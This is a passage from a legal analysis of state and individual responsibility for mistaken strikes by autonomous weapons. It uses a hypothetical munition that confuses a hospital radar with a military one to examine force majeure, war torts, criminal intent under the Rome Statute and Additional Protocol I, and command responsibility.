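Pacholska rejects a further argument for the subjective reading, that states often compensate the victims of mistakes without admitting legal responsibility. States pay in the same way for obvious violations, so such payments do not support that reading. In 1996, for instance, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on the airliner that the USS Vincennes had shot down, without accepting legal responsibility. The payment left open whether the attack was unlawful.

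Another argument comes from the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he mistakenly believed that Soviet troops were about to follow him. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because it judged him on the situation as it appeared to him at the time. But this was the criminal trial of an individual, and it does not by itself show that the same standard determines whether a state has broken a rule.

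#### Mistakes and precautions

Pacholska tests the law on an invented case. An automated system guards a military base and is programmed to recognise approaching attackers. One night, villagers fleeing an armed group run towards the base, carrying machetes for protection, and ignore the system's warnings. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, and authorises the system to fire after they too judge the villagers hostile. In the other, the system fires without any check. Pacholska sees no breach in the first version, provided nothing more could feasibly have been done, but sees a breach of the rules on both distinction and precautions in the second.

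The villagers die in both versions, and the sentries' check does not save them. The duty concerns conduct and requires feasible steps to verify the target, so a commander can fulfil it and still be wrong. The objective reading would make the state responsible in both versions.

The disagreement matters only if the attacking side took all feasible precautions. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after its crew mistook the hospital for a building held by the Taliban. Pacholska cites the American military's investigation as an example of the common view that an unintended attack on civilians violates both rules if it results from a failure to take feasible precautions.

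The idea of an honest mistake also fits autonomous weapons poorly. The crew at Kunduz had a false belief about a particular building. In the radar case, the user had no belief about the hospital's radar, and the munition only matched a signal to a stored description. Her only possible mistake was about the weapon, but she had seen it pick a wrong object in five of 100 tests, so she could not honestly have believed that it would never do so. The state would have to argue that taking the risk was reasonable, which again raises the question of whether she could feasibly have taken precautions, such as confining the munition to a smaller area, sending it at another time or using a different weapon.

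### Accidents and malfunctions

States have argued about the same problem in terms of accidents. In 2017 Switzerland told the group of government experts on autonomous weapons that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts and resulting harm caused by the autonomous weapons they use, "including due to malfunction or other undesired or unexpected outcomes". In 2021 the United States told the group that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such".

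These positions partly overlap. Switzerland refers to *unlawful* acts, so its statement does not make every malfunction a violation. The words "as such" in the American statement leave room for a violation if, say, officers ignored a known fault. Both governments could agree that a state is responsible if it carelessly uses a defective weapon. They seem to differ about a state whose weapon failed despite proper care. The United States would regard the harm as a tragedy but not a violation, while under the most natural reading of the Swiss position, the state would still be responsible.

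In 2022 the group of experts agreed that a state is responsible for all its internationally wrongful acts involving such weapons. Both sides can accept this because it does not settle which acts are wrongful.

The American position is easiest to defend when a part breaks. If a fin snaps off a well-maintained missile and the missile hits a house, few people would accuse the state of attacking civilians. But in the radar case nothing broke. The munition followed its software, which could not distinguish one kind of radar from another. An error that recurs at a measured rate is a feature of the weapon, and an army has to allow for it, as it does for stray shells when it fires near a town.

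A fault that no test revealed falls between these two cases. The developers might have trained the munition on every radar they knew of, but the one on the hospital might have been a new model. This is like the broken fin because nobody knew of the fault, but it is also like the known error rate because anyone could expect a port to contain unfamiliar equipment. Some of the experts whom Bo and colleagues consulted wanted technical and legal criteria for telling accidents from breaches. For example, developers could list and categorize possible failures in advance, though this gets harder as systems become more complex and less predictable. Pacholska warns against treating every malfunction of military AI as a technical error, because harm from technical errors has traditionally not counted as a breach of IHL.

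### Can the state plead force majeure?

Even if the strike breached a rule, the attacking state could try to excuse it. The 2001 articles recognise six defences, which protect a state against an otherwise well-founded claim, as the United Nations' *Circonstances excluant l'illicéité* explains. Gaeta thinks only one of them, force majeure, could apply to an unintended strike by an autonomous weapon.

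To use the defence in Article 23, a state must show that an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond its control, made it materially impossible to perform its obligation. The usual example is a storm that drives an aircraft into another country's airspace. The defence fails if the situation is due to the state's own conduct, alone or in combination with other factors, or if the state had assumed the risk of it.

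Read literally, the word "unforeseen" could make the defence either very easy or almost impossible to use. Nobody foresaw that the munition would hit that hospital on that day. But in a 1979 debate, Sir Francis Vallat, a British member of the Commission, doubted that anything could count as unforeseeable, since people have foreseen even earthquakes and volcanic eruptions, according to the United Nations' *1572e séance* (1979). Lawyers usually ask instead whether the event was of an easily foreseeable kind. A wrong strike by a munition with a known error rate clearly was, but one caused by a fault that careful testing had missed might not be.

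The requirement of material impossibility is a greater obstacle. The state could easily have met its obligation not to attack the hospital by not launching the munition over the city. It could call performance impossible only by counting from after the launch, once the user had lost contact with the munition and could no longer stop it, and the state would have largely caused that impossibility itself.

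The first exclusion is relevant because the state chose the weapon, the place and the time. But lawyers usually think the defence can survive if the state contributed unwittingly and in good faith, in a way that did not make the event any easier to foresee. This could help a state whose weapon failed because of the undetected fault, but not one that launched the weapon despite having read the test results.

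The second exclusion probably does not apply merely because a state used a weapon with a known error rate. To assume a risk in the legal sense, a state must usually accept it unequivocally towards the states to which it owes the obligation, for example in a treaty. The first exclusion deals better with the use of such a weapon.

Gaeta concludes that a state could not easily meet the conditions for force majeure. Pacholska writes that a simple mechanical malfunction usually does count as force majeure, and she distinguishes such malfunctions from design failures. Their views are compatible if the broken fin is a mechanical malfunction and the munition's confusion of radars is a design failure, which seems the natural way to classify them.

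Under Article 26, none of the six defences can excuse the violation of a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states may not depart from it even by agreement. In 2022 the Commission included the basic rules of IHL in a list of such norms, but did not specify which rules are basic. If the ban on attacking civilians is one of them, force majeure could not excuse a breach.

The defence would matter most on the objective reading, because a state that took proper care can still be in breach under that reading, whereas under the subjective reading it usually is not. Even if the defence succeeded, victims might still receive compensation, because Article 27 leaves open whether the state must compensate for material losses.

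### How far reparation extends

A state that has committed a wrongful act owes full reparation for the injury it caused, but one strike can set off a long chain of losses. The munition in the radar case might kill patients on the top floor. It might also leave the harbour without a radar it relied on, causing a ship to run aground that night. A shipping company might then move its business to another port, and a café by the docks might close.

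International tribunals do not award compensation for losses that are too remote from the wrong, even if those losses would not have happened without it. One test of remoteness is whether the loss was foreseeable. In 2007 the Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission said it would give weight to whether the wrongdoer reasonably should have foreseen the particular damage. Other tests are based on how direct or how close the connection was between the wrong and the loss. A state that intends a harm may have to pay for it even if that connection is distant.

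The deaths on the top floor would pass any of these tests, since anyone who fires an explosive weapon at a roof can foresee that it may kill people underneath. The ship's grounding is arguable, and might depend on whether ships obviously relied on that radar. The café's closure is almost certainly too remote.

Foresight matters in a different way when setting compensation than when deciding whether there was a breach. Once a tribunal has found a breach, it mainly considers what harm one should expect from destroying a radar on a hospital roof. The fact that nobody could predict the munition would select that roof matters much less. An autonomous weapon's unpredictability is therefore a poor argument for reducing compensation, though a software agent that could cause many unrelated kinds of harm might raise harder questions.

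### War torts

The attacking state may not have breached any obligation. If its officers took all feasible precautions, expected little civilian harm and directed the munition at known military radars, the victims' state has no claim on the subjective reading. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) proposes borrowing from tort law to deal with such cases.

Crootof imagines an armed autonomous vessel that sinks a cruise ship, and a land-based system that kills everyone in a remote village. If nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, then on Crootof's reading of the law nobody has committed a war crime. Crootof thinks it would be a mistake to criminalize the weapons themselves, because they are too useful militarily and may even spare civilians. Crootof compares the situation to the Industrial Revolution, when railways and factories began injuring large numbers of strangers whom nobody meant to hurt.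 Societies responded by developing modern tort law, which allowed dangerous but valuable activities to continue and compensated the people they injured.

Crootof defines a war tort as a serious violation of international humanitarian law for which a state is responsible, whether or not any individual is guilty of a crime. Crootof argues for strict liability, under which victims would not have to prove fault, and notes that Michael Reisman had made a related proposal nearly 20 years earlier. Reisman proposed that states should compensate civilians for unintended injuries even if nobody had violated the law of war.

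If an accident is not a violation of IHL, as the United States maintains, a regime for violations would not cover it, even if the regime required no proof of fault. A careful state whose weapon failed would then be liable only if liability depended on the harm itself, as in Reisman's proposal.

#### Incentives

Liability without fault could also make weapons safer. Suppose a state expects to launch 400 munitions over cities, with an error rate of 5 per cent and an average of $2 million in compensation for each wrong strike. It would expect to pay $40 million. Halving the error rate would save $20 million, so the state would have a financial reason to spend up to that amount on better testing. If it had to pay only when it was careless, it would have no such reason to improve a weapon that already met the accepted standard.

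But a state at war may not behave like a factory owner. It might regard $40 million as a small price for destroying an enemy's air defences, and critics could fairly object that it was buying permission to kill civilians. Crootof would presumably answer that war torts are meant to complement criminal law, so deliberate and reckless attacks would still be crimes. A state might still present a deliberate attack as an accident and pay compensation to avoid an investigation.

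Applying the regime only to autonomous weapons could also do harm. Suppose an army could choose between 40 autonomous munitions, which would make two wrong strikes on average, and 40 artillery attacks, which would make six. If it had to compensate only the victims of the munitions, artillery would be cheaper even though it would hit three times as many civilian buildings. Covering all weapons would remove this incentive. Crootof treats autonomous weapons as a test case and suggests that states could extend the regime to other weapons if it worked. The distortion would remain until they did, and governments might resist the regime more strongly if they expected it to eventually cover all their weapons.

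#### Would states accept it?

International law already holds states liable for unintended and unforeseen harm in one area. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, regardless of fault. When a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada could claim compensation without showing that anyone had been careless. The Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had claimed.

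Space accidents are rare, though, and usually involve states at peace. Crootof acknowledges a less encouraging precedent in environmental law, where states have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability but brought few of them into force. States may not pay even after a tribunal has ruled against them. In 2009 the Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission awarded each country more than $160 million for the other's violations, and neither is known to have paid.

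The proposal would also do little for people whose own government injured them. If the munition hit a hospital in a civil war, no foreign state would have suffered an injury, so none would be likely to bring a claim. Victims would need a right to bring claims themselves, which international law rarely gives them.

How much war torts would add depends on the dispute about mistakes. If Gaeta is right, a state already violates IHL when its weapon attacks a civilian object by mistake, however careful its officers were, and victims mostly lack a court that can hear their claim and a state willing to pay. If the subjective reading is right, war torts would fill a gap in the law. But the governments that favour that reading have the least reason to agree to the proposal, because they would be accepting a liability they believe they do not have now.

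## When does the user of an unpredictable weapon commit a war crime?

If the strike on the hospital killed two patients, a prosecutor might charge the user who launched the munition with a war crime, whether or not the attacking state owes reparation. The user's guilt could depend on which treaty's definition the court applied. Additional Protocol I, which states enforce mainly through their own courts, requires an unlawful attack to be "wilful", and judges have interpreted this to include people who knowingly risk civilian lives. The Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge", and judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) have ruled that knowing of a risk is not enough.

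### The criminal act

Gaeta holds that the user always performs the criminal act, even in an "unintended engagement", the US Department of Defense's term for a strike on something the operator did not mean to hit. Gaeta therefore rejects the defence that the munition attacked the hospital and the user did not. If Gaeta is right, the main dispute is about the user's state of mind.

The treaties also differ on whether an attack must cause harm. Under the protocol, an unlawful attack is a war crime only if it kills or injures civilians. Under the Rome Statute, it is a crime to direct an attack at civilians or civilian objects even if nobody is hurt. Bo and colleagues expect this difference to matter for autonomous weapons, because it may be hard to prove that an attack caused a death if nobody can reconstruct how the weapon selected its target. This difficulty is easy to overstate, because investigators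 could probably show that the munition exploded on that roof and killed the patients even if they never learned why it struck there.

### Wilful attacks

The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol defines "wilfully" broadly. A person acts wilfully if she has her mind on the act and its consequences and wills them. She also acts wilfully if she is uncertain of a result but accepts that it may happen, which the commentary calls recklessness. Ordinary negligence does not count, because a negligent person does not have her mind on the consequences.

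The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) adopted this definition in 2003 in the trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. But the judges also wrote that a prosecutor must show that the accused "was aware or should have been aware" that the victims were civilians, which is hard to reconcile with the definition because "should have been aware" normally describes negligence. They probably meant that someone who deliberately shoots at a person cannot escape conviction by claiming an unreasonable belief that the person was a soldier. If so, this wording would not help to convict a user who never thought about the hospital, because she did not choose to attack anyone in it.

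Pavle Strugar was a Yugoslav general whose troops shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik in December 1991. In his case, the appeals chamber of the ICTY (2008) repeated that recklessness is enough. Strugar's lawyers pointed to a finding that the troops had fired "without disciplined direction and targeting correction". They argued that this amounted to gross negligence or, alternatively, indirect intent, but that the crime required direct intent. A user whose munition selects targets badly might make a similar argument.

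The appeals judges rejected it because of the facts. The shelling had gone on for more than ten hours and there were no military targets in the Old Town, so the troops must have known they would hit civilians. The appeals judges upheld the trial judges' finding that the shelling was deliberate, so they did not need to rely on recklessness to decide the case. The port in the radar case contains real air-defence radars, which makes it much harder to infer that the user was attacking civilians.

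The chamber also ruled that the accused need not have intended to attack *particular* civilians, which would help the prosecutor. If the user knowingly exposed the city's civilians to an unjustified risk, it would be no defence that she could not tell which of them the munition would kill.

The required level of risk is unclear. In 1999 the tribunal's appeals chamber described dolus eventualis as awareness that a result was "most likely". In 2003 a trial chamber wrote that even conduct that carried minimal risk could amount to intentional killing if it showed manifest indifference to human life. Neither case was about choosing targets, but the difference matters because using a munition with a 5 per cent error rate could meet the second test but not the first. Bo and colleagues add that whether "wilfully" includes recklessness at all is still open to debate.

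### What "will occur" means

Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets the mental element for all the crimes in the statute "unless otherwise provided". A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

ICC judges first interpreted Article 30 in a way that favored prosecutors. In 2007 a pre-trial chamber, which decides whether a case should go to trial, held that the article included dolus eventualis. The case was against Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader accused of using child soldiers. Two years later, another pre-trial chamber of the ICC (2009) held the opposite in the case against Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose troops had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic.

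The Bemba chamber relied mainly on the words "will occur". It reasoned that the drafters could have written "may occur" if they had wanted to include dolus eventualis. It defined the standard as virtual certainty, meaning that the consequence will follow unless something unexpected prevents it. The judges found too little evidence that Bemba had been virtually certain his troops would commit crimes, and they sent him to trial only as a commander who had failed to stop them.

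The judges also cited the drafting history. Drafts from 1996 onward included a definition of recklessness, which a working group deleted at the final conference in Rome in 1998. The judges concluded that the drafters had meant to exclude both recklessness and dolus eventualis, which they treated as equivalent. The deletion is weaker evidence than it looks because, according to a note in the 1996 draft, the definition was to apply only where the statute explicitly made a crime punishable if committed recklessly. The working group may have deleted it simply because no crime in the final text needed it. The argument from the words "will occur" is much stronger and does not depend on the drafts.

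Later chambers agreed with the Bemba decision. The judges who convicted Lubanga in 2012 rejected dolus eventualis, and those who convicted Germain Katanga, another Congolese militia leader, in March 2014 required virtual certainty. The ICC's appeals chamber settled the matter for most purposes that December, holding in its *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Thomas Lubanga Dyilo against his conviction* (2014) that "will occur" refers to future events that are virtually certain.

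#### Could "intentionally" mean something else?

The articles on unlawful attacks have their own mental element, because they punish "intentionally" directing an attack at civilians. Lawyers disagree about whether that word means the same as intent under Article 30. Bo and colleagues, citing earlier articles by Marta Bo and the American law professor Jens David Ohlin, explain that if the crime extends to dolus eventualis, a user is guilty when she accepts a high probability that the attack will violate the rules on distinction or proportionality.

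This reading is hard to defend. Drafters who add the word "intentionally" to a crime usually want to make it harder to commit by accident. In 2008 the pre-trial chamber in Katanga's case read the crime of attacking civilians as covering, first of all, people who aim at civilians. Case Matrix Network, which publishes guides to international criminal law, comments that recklessness may also be insufficient for the separate crime of attacking hospitals, schools and places of worship. Ohlin himself is among the many scholars who conclude that Article 30 generally excludes recklessness.

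Gaeta cites Bo for the broader point that users of intelligent weapons may escape conviction for crimes that require direct or indirect intent, because they cannot foresee everything such a weapon might do. But it would be enough for a prosecutor to prove that the user was virtually certain the weapon would attack something civilian, however little she understood about why.

### Four versions of the radar case

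The outcome of a trial would depend on what the user wanted and knew when she launched the munition.

| The user's state of mind | Additional Protocol I, as the ICTY read it | Rome Statute, as the ICC reads it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She wanted the hospital hit | Guilty | Guilty |
| She was virtually certain that it would be hit | Guilty | Probably guilty |
| She knew of a serious risk | Guilty if the court finds her reckless | Not guilty |
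| She never thought of it | Not guilty | Not guilty |

In the first version, the user adds the hospital radar's signal to the munition's target description. No lawyer would doubt that this is intentional. It would be less clear if she launched the munition over the city in the usual way and hoped that it would attack the hospital. In a city with 200 civilian radars, her chance of success would be only one in 4,000, and a court might doubt that she had directed an attack at the hospital. Bo and colleagues worry that an autonomous weapon could help its user hide her intent. If she loaded the hospital radar's signal and could delete it afterwards, she might blame the strike on the munition's well-known error rate.

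In the second version, the enemy has switched off its air-defence radars. The user knows that the only signal the munition can still follow comes from the hospital. She launches it anyway because she wants the air-defence crews to stay frightened and keep their radars off, and she would be glad if it missed the hospital. Bo and colleagues consider this kind of indirect intent sufficient under both treaties. There is slightly more doubt about the Rome Statute because of the emphasis in Katanga's case on aiming at civilians.

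In the third version, she has read that the munition confuses harbour radars with military ones and picks the wrong object half the time when one is within reach. She also knows that the port is full of harbour radars. On the ICTY's reading of the protocol, she could be guilty if she had no good reason to take such a risk. Under the Rome Statute, she would probably be acquitted of directing an attack at civilians or civilian objects, because a 50% chance of attacking a civilian object is far from virtual certainty.

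A court might struggle to decide whether a case matches the third version or the fourth, partly because lawyers disagree about how much the user must know. Some say that users of complex weapons need technical knowledge of how the weapons work. Experts whom Bo and colleagues consulted thought it was enough to know the likely effects of a particular attack. Users are also entitled to assume that the people who tested a weapon and wrote its manual did their jobs properly. But if the manual warned against using the munition near harbours and the user had read it, that would help prove she knew of the risk.

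The fourth version is ordinary negligence, which neither treaty punishes as a war crime of unlawful attack. Many users may fall into this category because of automation bias, or because a weapon's design hides its weaknesses. A user trained as Patriot crews were before 2003 might never suspect that the munition could confuse two radars.

Some countries punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, while others treat such negligence as a disciplinary matter. After the American attack on the hospital in Kunduz in 2015, the US military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted none. It did not regard the attack as a war crime because the crew had not known they were firing on a hospital.

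### One launch or forty?

If the same user launches 40 munitions over the port, the chance of at least one wrong strike is about 87 per cent, assuming the test range's error rate of 5 per cent and independent errors. This is probably still too low for the ICC. A result is virtually certain if only something unexpected could prevent it, but here there is a 13 per cent chance that ordinary luck will prevent any wrong strike. The user would need to launch 90 munitions for the chance of a wrong strike to reach 99 per cent. If she knew that the munition erred half the time near harbour radars, seven launches would be enough.

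These figures matter only if a court can consider the launches together, and no ICC ruling clearly settles whether it can do so for unlawful attacks. In Bemba's case, the judges asked whether crimes were a virtually certain consequence of implementing "the common plan". A plan may involve many separate acts, so a prosecutor could argue that the user should be judged on her plan to launch all 40. But the judges were discussing people who commit crimes jointly, and did not decide whether one person's small risks can add up to a virtual certainty.

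The prosecutor gets more help from the meaning of "attack". According to the Galić judgment, the commentary on the protocol treats an attack as a specific military operation limited in time and place. The tribunal had also defined an attack as a course of conduct involving acts of violence. Forty launches over one port on one night would fit both definitions, but forty launches against different cities over a year would not fit the first.

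One objection is that almost any risk becomes a certainty over enough attacks. A general who orders artillery fire every day for a year can be sure that some shells will hit houses, even if every attack is lawful. If that knowledge were enough for guilt, nobody could legally fight a long war.

A shell that misses a barracks and hits a house causes incidental harm, which the proportionality rule allows within limits. But a munition that mistakes a civilian radar for a military one homes in on the civilian radar itself. The user can therefore be certain not only that some harm will occur, but that the munitions will attack civilian objects. A defence lawyer would reply that the user directed all of them at air-defence radars and that their mistakes were not her aim. The ICC has not had to choose between these arguments.

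A reasonable compromise would be to add up the risks from all the launches that the user decided on together. This would stop her from treating one operation as 40 unrelated risks to avoid liability, and stop the prosecutor from counting every attack in the war. The result would still depend on what she knew about the errors. If every copy of the munition shares a flaw that matters only in one city in 20, and she does not know which, then more launches over a single city do not make a wrong strike more certain.

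The prosecutor would also have a much better chance of success with a charge of attacking civilian objects in general than with one of attacking hospitals. With 200 civilian radars in the city, the chance that 40 launches would destroy the one on the hospital is about 1 per cent at the test range's error rate, and still under 10 per cent if the munition errs half the time. The user could therefore be virtually certain of hitting some civilian object but far from certain of hitting a hospital.

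### Is an indiscriminate attack a crime?

Neither treaty contains a separate crime that matches IHL's ban on indiscriminate attacks. The prosecutor therefore cannot charge the user just with sending a weapon into a crowded port when it could not reliably tell military radars from civilian ones. That charge would be simpler to bring than one that depends on what the user aimed at.

Additional Protocol I comes closest to covering this case. It makes launching an indiscriminate attack a war crime if done "in the knowledge that such attack will cause excessive loss" of life or damage among civilians. In a commentary passage reproduced by Case Matrix Network, the ICRC explains that this provision concerns attacks that affect civilians incidentally. In Galić's case, the ICTY made the crime somewhat easier to prove by requiring knowledge only of circumstances from which one would expect excessive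 casualties.

The equivalent crime in the Rome Statute is narrower. The harm must be "clearly" excessive in relation to the "overall" military advantage, and the word "overall" allows an army to count more of an operation's benefits. If the port's air defences were important enough, two deaths might not be excessive under either treaty. The user would then have committed neither crime, even if the weapon was unsuitable for the place.

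Judges have partly filled this gap by linking indiscriminate attacks to the crime of attacking civilians, in two different ways. In Galić's case, they wrote that indiscriminate attacks "may qualify as direct attacks against civilians". In Strugar's, they treated an attack's indiscriminate character as a possible indication that civilians were the target. The second approach gives the user a better defence, because indiscriminate fire is then only evidence of her intent, which she can rebut with evidence such as orders and maps showing that she was targeting the air-defence radars.

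The ICC took a similar approach in 2019, when it convicted Bosco Ntaganda, also a Congolese militia leader. The trial judges held that the crime of attacking civilians can include attacks on an area rather than on specific military targets, if the attacker knew that civilians were there. The user in the radar case knew that civilians lived in the port. But Ntaganda's troops attacked people directly and at close range, so the case gives little guidance on a machine that searches for military equipment and makes mistakes.

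#### How specific must the target be?

Bo and colleagues ask what it means to direct an attack at a specific military objective when the weapon finds its own targets. The protocol forbids bombarding a city by treating several clearly separate military objectives in it as one. On one reading, an autonomous weapon that attacks several separate targets without further approval might break this rule. On another, the attack might be lawful if the targets belong to a larger identifiable military objective, such as a network of linked air-defence radars. The first reading would rule out much of what loitering munitions are designed to do. The second would permit it, but could cover a wide range of targets if armies were free to decide what counts as a network.

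#### Failures of precaution

Failing to take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target, breaches IHL, but neither treaty makes that failure a war crime in itself. A user who never asked for a map of the port's civilian radars could put her state in breach without committing a war crime.

A court could still use her failure as evidence. If she had a map in front of her and refused to look at it, the court might infer that she wanted to hit civilians or was indifferent to them. That inference would be harder to draw if the omission was common practice in her unit. Bo and colleagues also note that states have not agreed on what verification means for these weapons. A user might have to verify the actual target, the type of target, or every object in the area that could set the weapon off. A court can infer less from her failure to make a check that the law did not clearly require.

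### Failing to stop an attack

Some munitions allow their users to call off an attack. Suppose a user launches one in good faith, but its camera then shows it diving towards a hospital. She has 20 seconds to press the abort button and decides not to. Morally, this seems close to launching it at the hospital on purpose. International humanitarian law requires her to cancel the attack, but it is unsettled whether an individual who fails to do so commits a war crime.

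The protocol obliges states to repress grave breaches that result from "a failure to act when under a duty to do so", and some countries punish war crimes committed by omission. Bo and colleagues report Gaeta's view that customary law allows states to do this but does not require it. The drafters of the Rome Statute considered a general rule on omissions but could not agree on one, so the lack of a rule can be argued either way.

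The distinction between acting and failing to act could produce strange results. Suppose every copy of the munition misreads a signal in this city. If the user launches 40 munitions one at a time and sees the first hit a clinic, each later launch is a new act, committed with knowledge of the fault. If she launches all 40 at once, she can only choose after the first strike whether to abort the other 39. If she lets them continue, she may have committed no crime, even though she has the same knowledge and the same people die as in the first case.

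In 1968 an English court upheld the assault conviction of a driver who had stopped his car on a policeman's foot, perhaps by accident, and then refused to move it. The judges treated the episode as one continuing act, which became criminal once he knew about the foot and decided to stay there. A prosecutor could similarly argue that an attack continues until the munition explodes, and that the user is still carrying it out while she watches. This seems better than a general crime of omission, because it applies only to someone who started the attack.

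Both solutions depend on the user being able to intervene. A user who has lost contact with the munition, or has only half a second to react, cannot be guilty of failing to stop it. This gives armies an incentive to buy weapons that nobody can call off, since doing so could reduce their users' legal exposure. To offset this, the law would have to make the decision to launch such a weapon harder to justify.

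### Should reckless attacks be a crime?

The third version of the radar case is the most troubling, because the ICC would probably acquit the user even though she knew of a serious danger. A post on the legal blog Rethinking SLIC suggests changing the intent requirement so that courts can convict people who recklessly design or deploy autonomous weapons. States could do this without amending the Rome Statute because, as Bo and colleagues point out, they can treat dolus eventualis as sufficient under their own criminal law.

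One argument for the change is that a standard of virtual certainty suits these weapons badly. A soldier with a rifle usually knows whom he is shooting at, so his intentions are a fairly good guide to whether a killing was murder or an accident, but the user of an autonomous weapon usually knows only probabilities. If the law disregards every probability that isn't close to 100 per cent, it disregards most of what she knew and most of what she could have done better.

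#### Distinction and proportionality

In 2013, Ohlin criticised the ICTY's reading of "wilfully". Commanders often attack a military target knowing that civilians nearby may die, and the proportionality rule allows this if the expected harm is not excessive. Ohlin argued that if accepting a possible civilian death counted as intentionally attacking civilians, all these commanders would be guilty and the proportionality rule would be redundant.

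The ICRC's definition is open to this objection because it requires only that a person accept the possibility of a result, whether or not the risk was justified. Recklessness in common-law systems covers only unjustified risks, so a crime based on it would not cover lawful attacks. A separate crime of reckless attack, with lower penalties, would also avoid calling someone an intentional killer of civilians when she hoped nobody would be hurt.

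#### Fair warning

People should be able to know in advance what the law forbids. Article 22 of the Rome Statute requires judges to interpret the definitions of crimes strictly, and the Bemba chamber gave this as a reason for not reading recklessness into Article 30. The judges did not want to replace existing law with law they might prefer.

This is a good argument against judges changing the standard, but a weak one against states changing it by treaty or statute, since a new crime would apply only to later attacks. The harder problem is defining the crime clearly enough. No treaty sets an acceptable error rate, so a user told that her munition errs 5 per cent of the time could not look up whether that was too high. Courts apply similarly vague standards to reckless driving, but they can draw on many earlier driving cases and hardly any about the use of autonomous weapons.

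#### Lawful risks and other weapons

A new crime might also discourage people from taking risks they ought to take. Suppose the user can choose between the munition, which testers have found to err 5 per cent of the time in cities like this one, and artillery that hits a civilian building in 15 per cent of attacks. If nobody has measured the artillery's record, she may feel safer from prosecution choosing it, because the munition's test report would prove that she knew of the risk, whereas with artillery she could say that the danger was never clear to her.

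Requiring the risk to be unjustified partly solves this. A court would have to ask what else she could have done, and choosing the weapon that was likely to harm the fewest civilians would be a strong defence. But soldiers under pressure may think more about the chance of a trial than about the details of a defence. The law could reduce the problem by also treating the use of a weapon without any information about its errors as a possible sign of recklessness.

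A crime limited to autonomous weapons would give armies a reason to prefer other weapons that might kill more civilians. This is also the main drawback of war torts limited to autonomous weapons. A crime covering every weapon would avoid this problem, though governments might resist it more strongly.

#### The limits of criminal law

Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, warns against relying too heavily on prosecutions. Once machines act too fast for people to supervise them, it may be impossible to prove the mental element of any crime. Saxon argues that states should not respond by stretching the limits that fairness to the accused places on criminal law, and should instead rely more on the rules of state responsibility. Designs that keep people and machines working together would also help, because people would still make decisions for which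 a court could judge them.

This argument is persuasive when the user could not have known what her weapon would do. It is less persuasive when she read the test results and launched the munition anyway, since convicting her would not stretch the idea of personal guilt very far. Ordinary criminal law often punishes people for knowingly taking serious risks, and her victims had no say in whether she took this one.

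Courts would still acquit a user of a crime of recklessness if she was unaware of the risk, even if she had the test report and didn't read it. That gives users a reason not to read such reports, unless courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The crime would also not cover a user whose army never gave her the report.

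## Can commanders and developers be held liable instead?

If the army never showed the user its test report, a prosecutor might turn to people who had read it or should have asked for it, most likely the commander who sent her and the developers who built the munition. Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. It looks especially promising because a court can convict a commander based on what he should have known. Developers may understand the munition better than anyone in the army, but they usually know little about the attack.

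### The elements of command responsibility

The prosecutor must first show that the accused was the superior of the people who committed the crime. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, explains that this depends on effective control, the material ability to prevent crimes, repress them or refer them to the authorities. An officer whose troops routinely ignore him may lack effective control, and someone with no rank may have it if fighters obey him. The prosecutor must also show that the subordinates committed a crime or were about to commit one, that the superior knew this or was at fault for not knowing, and that he failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crime.

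The Rome Statute also requires the crime to occur "as a result of" the superior's failure to control his forces properly. Judges disagree about what this means, partly because failing to punish a crime cannot have caused it.

Treaties differ on when a superior is at fault for not knowing about a crime. Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, superiors are liable if they knew of the crime or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that it was happening or about to happen. The ICTY's statute used the phrase "had reason to know", which its judges interpreted as requiring that the superior had access to information that would have put him on notice. An unopened report in his office could be enough.

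Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders liable if they "should have known" about their troops' crimes. In Bemba's case, the pre-trial judges took this to mean that a commander must actively find out what his troops are doing, even if no information has reached him. If the report on the munition never left the test range, the commander would have had no notice under the protocol, but he could still be at fault under the Rome Statute if a reasonable commander would have asked for the report.

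Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, suggest that this standard might require a commander to learn what his weapons can and cannot do, question the information they give him, and install updates that make them more accurate. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) objects that commanders often lack technical expertise, but Buchan and Tsagourias do not accept this as an excuse. They concede that nobody could know every way a highly adaptive weapon might respond to its surroundings, but argue that a reasonable commander would not use a weapon where he could not reliably predict its behaviour.

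### Why the lower standard often fails

The lower standard applies only to what the commander knew about the crime, so it does not make the crime itself easier to prove. Spadaro argues that a subordinate must have committed or been about to commit the crime with all its elements, including the mental element. If the user is not guilty because she was unaware of the danger, her commander is not liable as her superior either, however careless he was.

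Command responsibility works well when the user is plainly guilty, but then she can be prosecuted herself, so the doctrine does little to fill a responsibility gap. For example, a commander who should have known that she was adding the hospital radar's signal to the munition's target description could be liable for not stopping her.

The two treaties also have different gaps. The protocol, as the ICTY read it, covers reckless attacks by the user, but makes the user's commander liable only if he had information that should have alerted him. The Rome Statute requires the commander to seek out that information, but does not cover reckless attacks. Neither treaty lets a prosecutor combine the broader crime with the broader duty to find out, although a country could allow this in its own law.

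Spadaro points out that a weapon's first malfunction may be nobody's crime, but it puts both the user and her superior on notice. The superior may then have to ground the weapon until somebody reprograms it. If he lets her keep using it, he can be liable for crimes she then commits with the required state of mind. Such notice helps establish liability mainly under the protocol, because at the ICC one wrong strike would rarely make anyone virtually certain of another, unless it revealed a fault that recurs every time.

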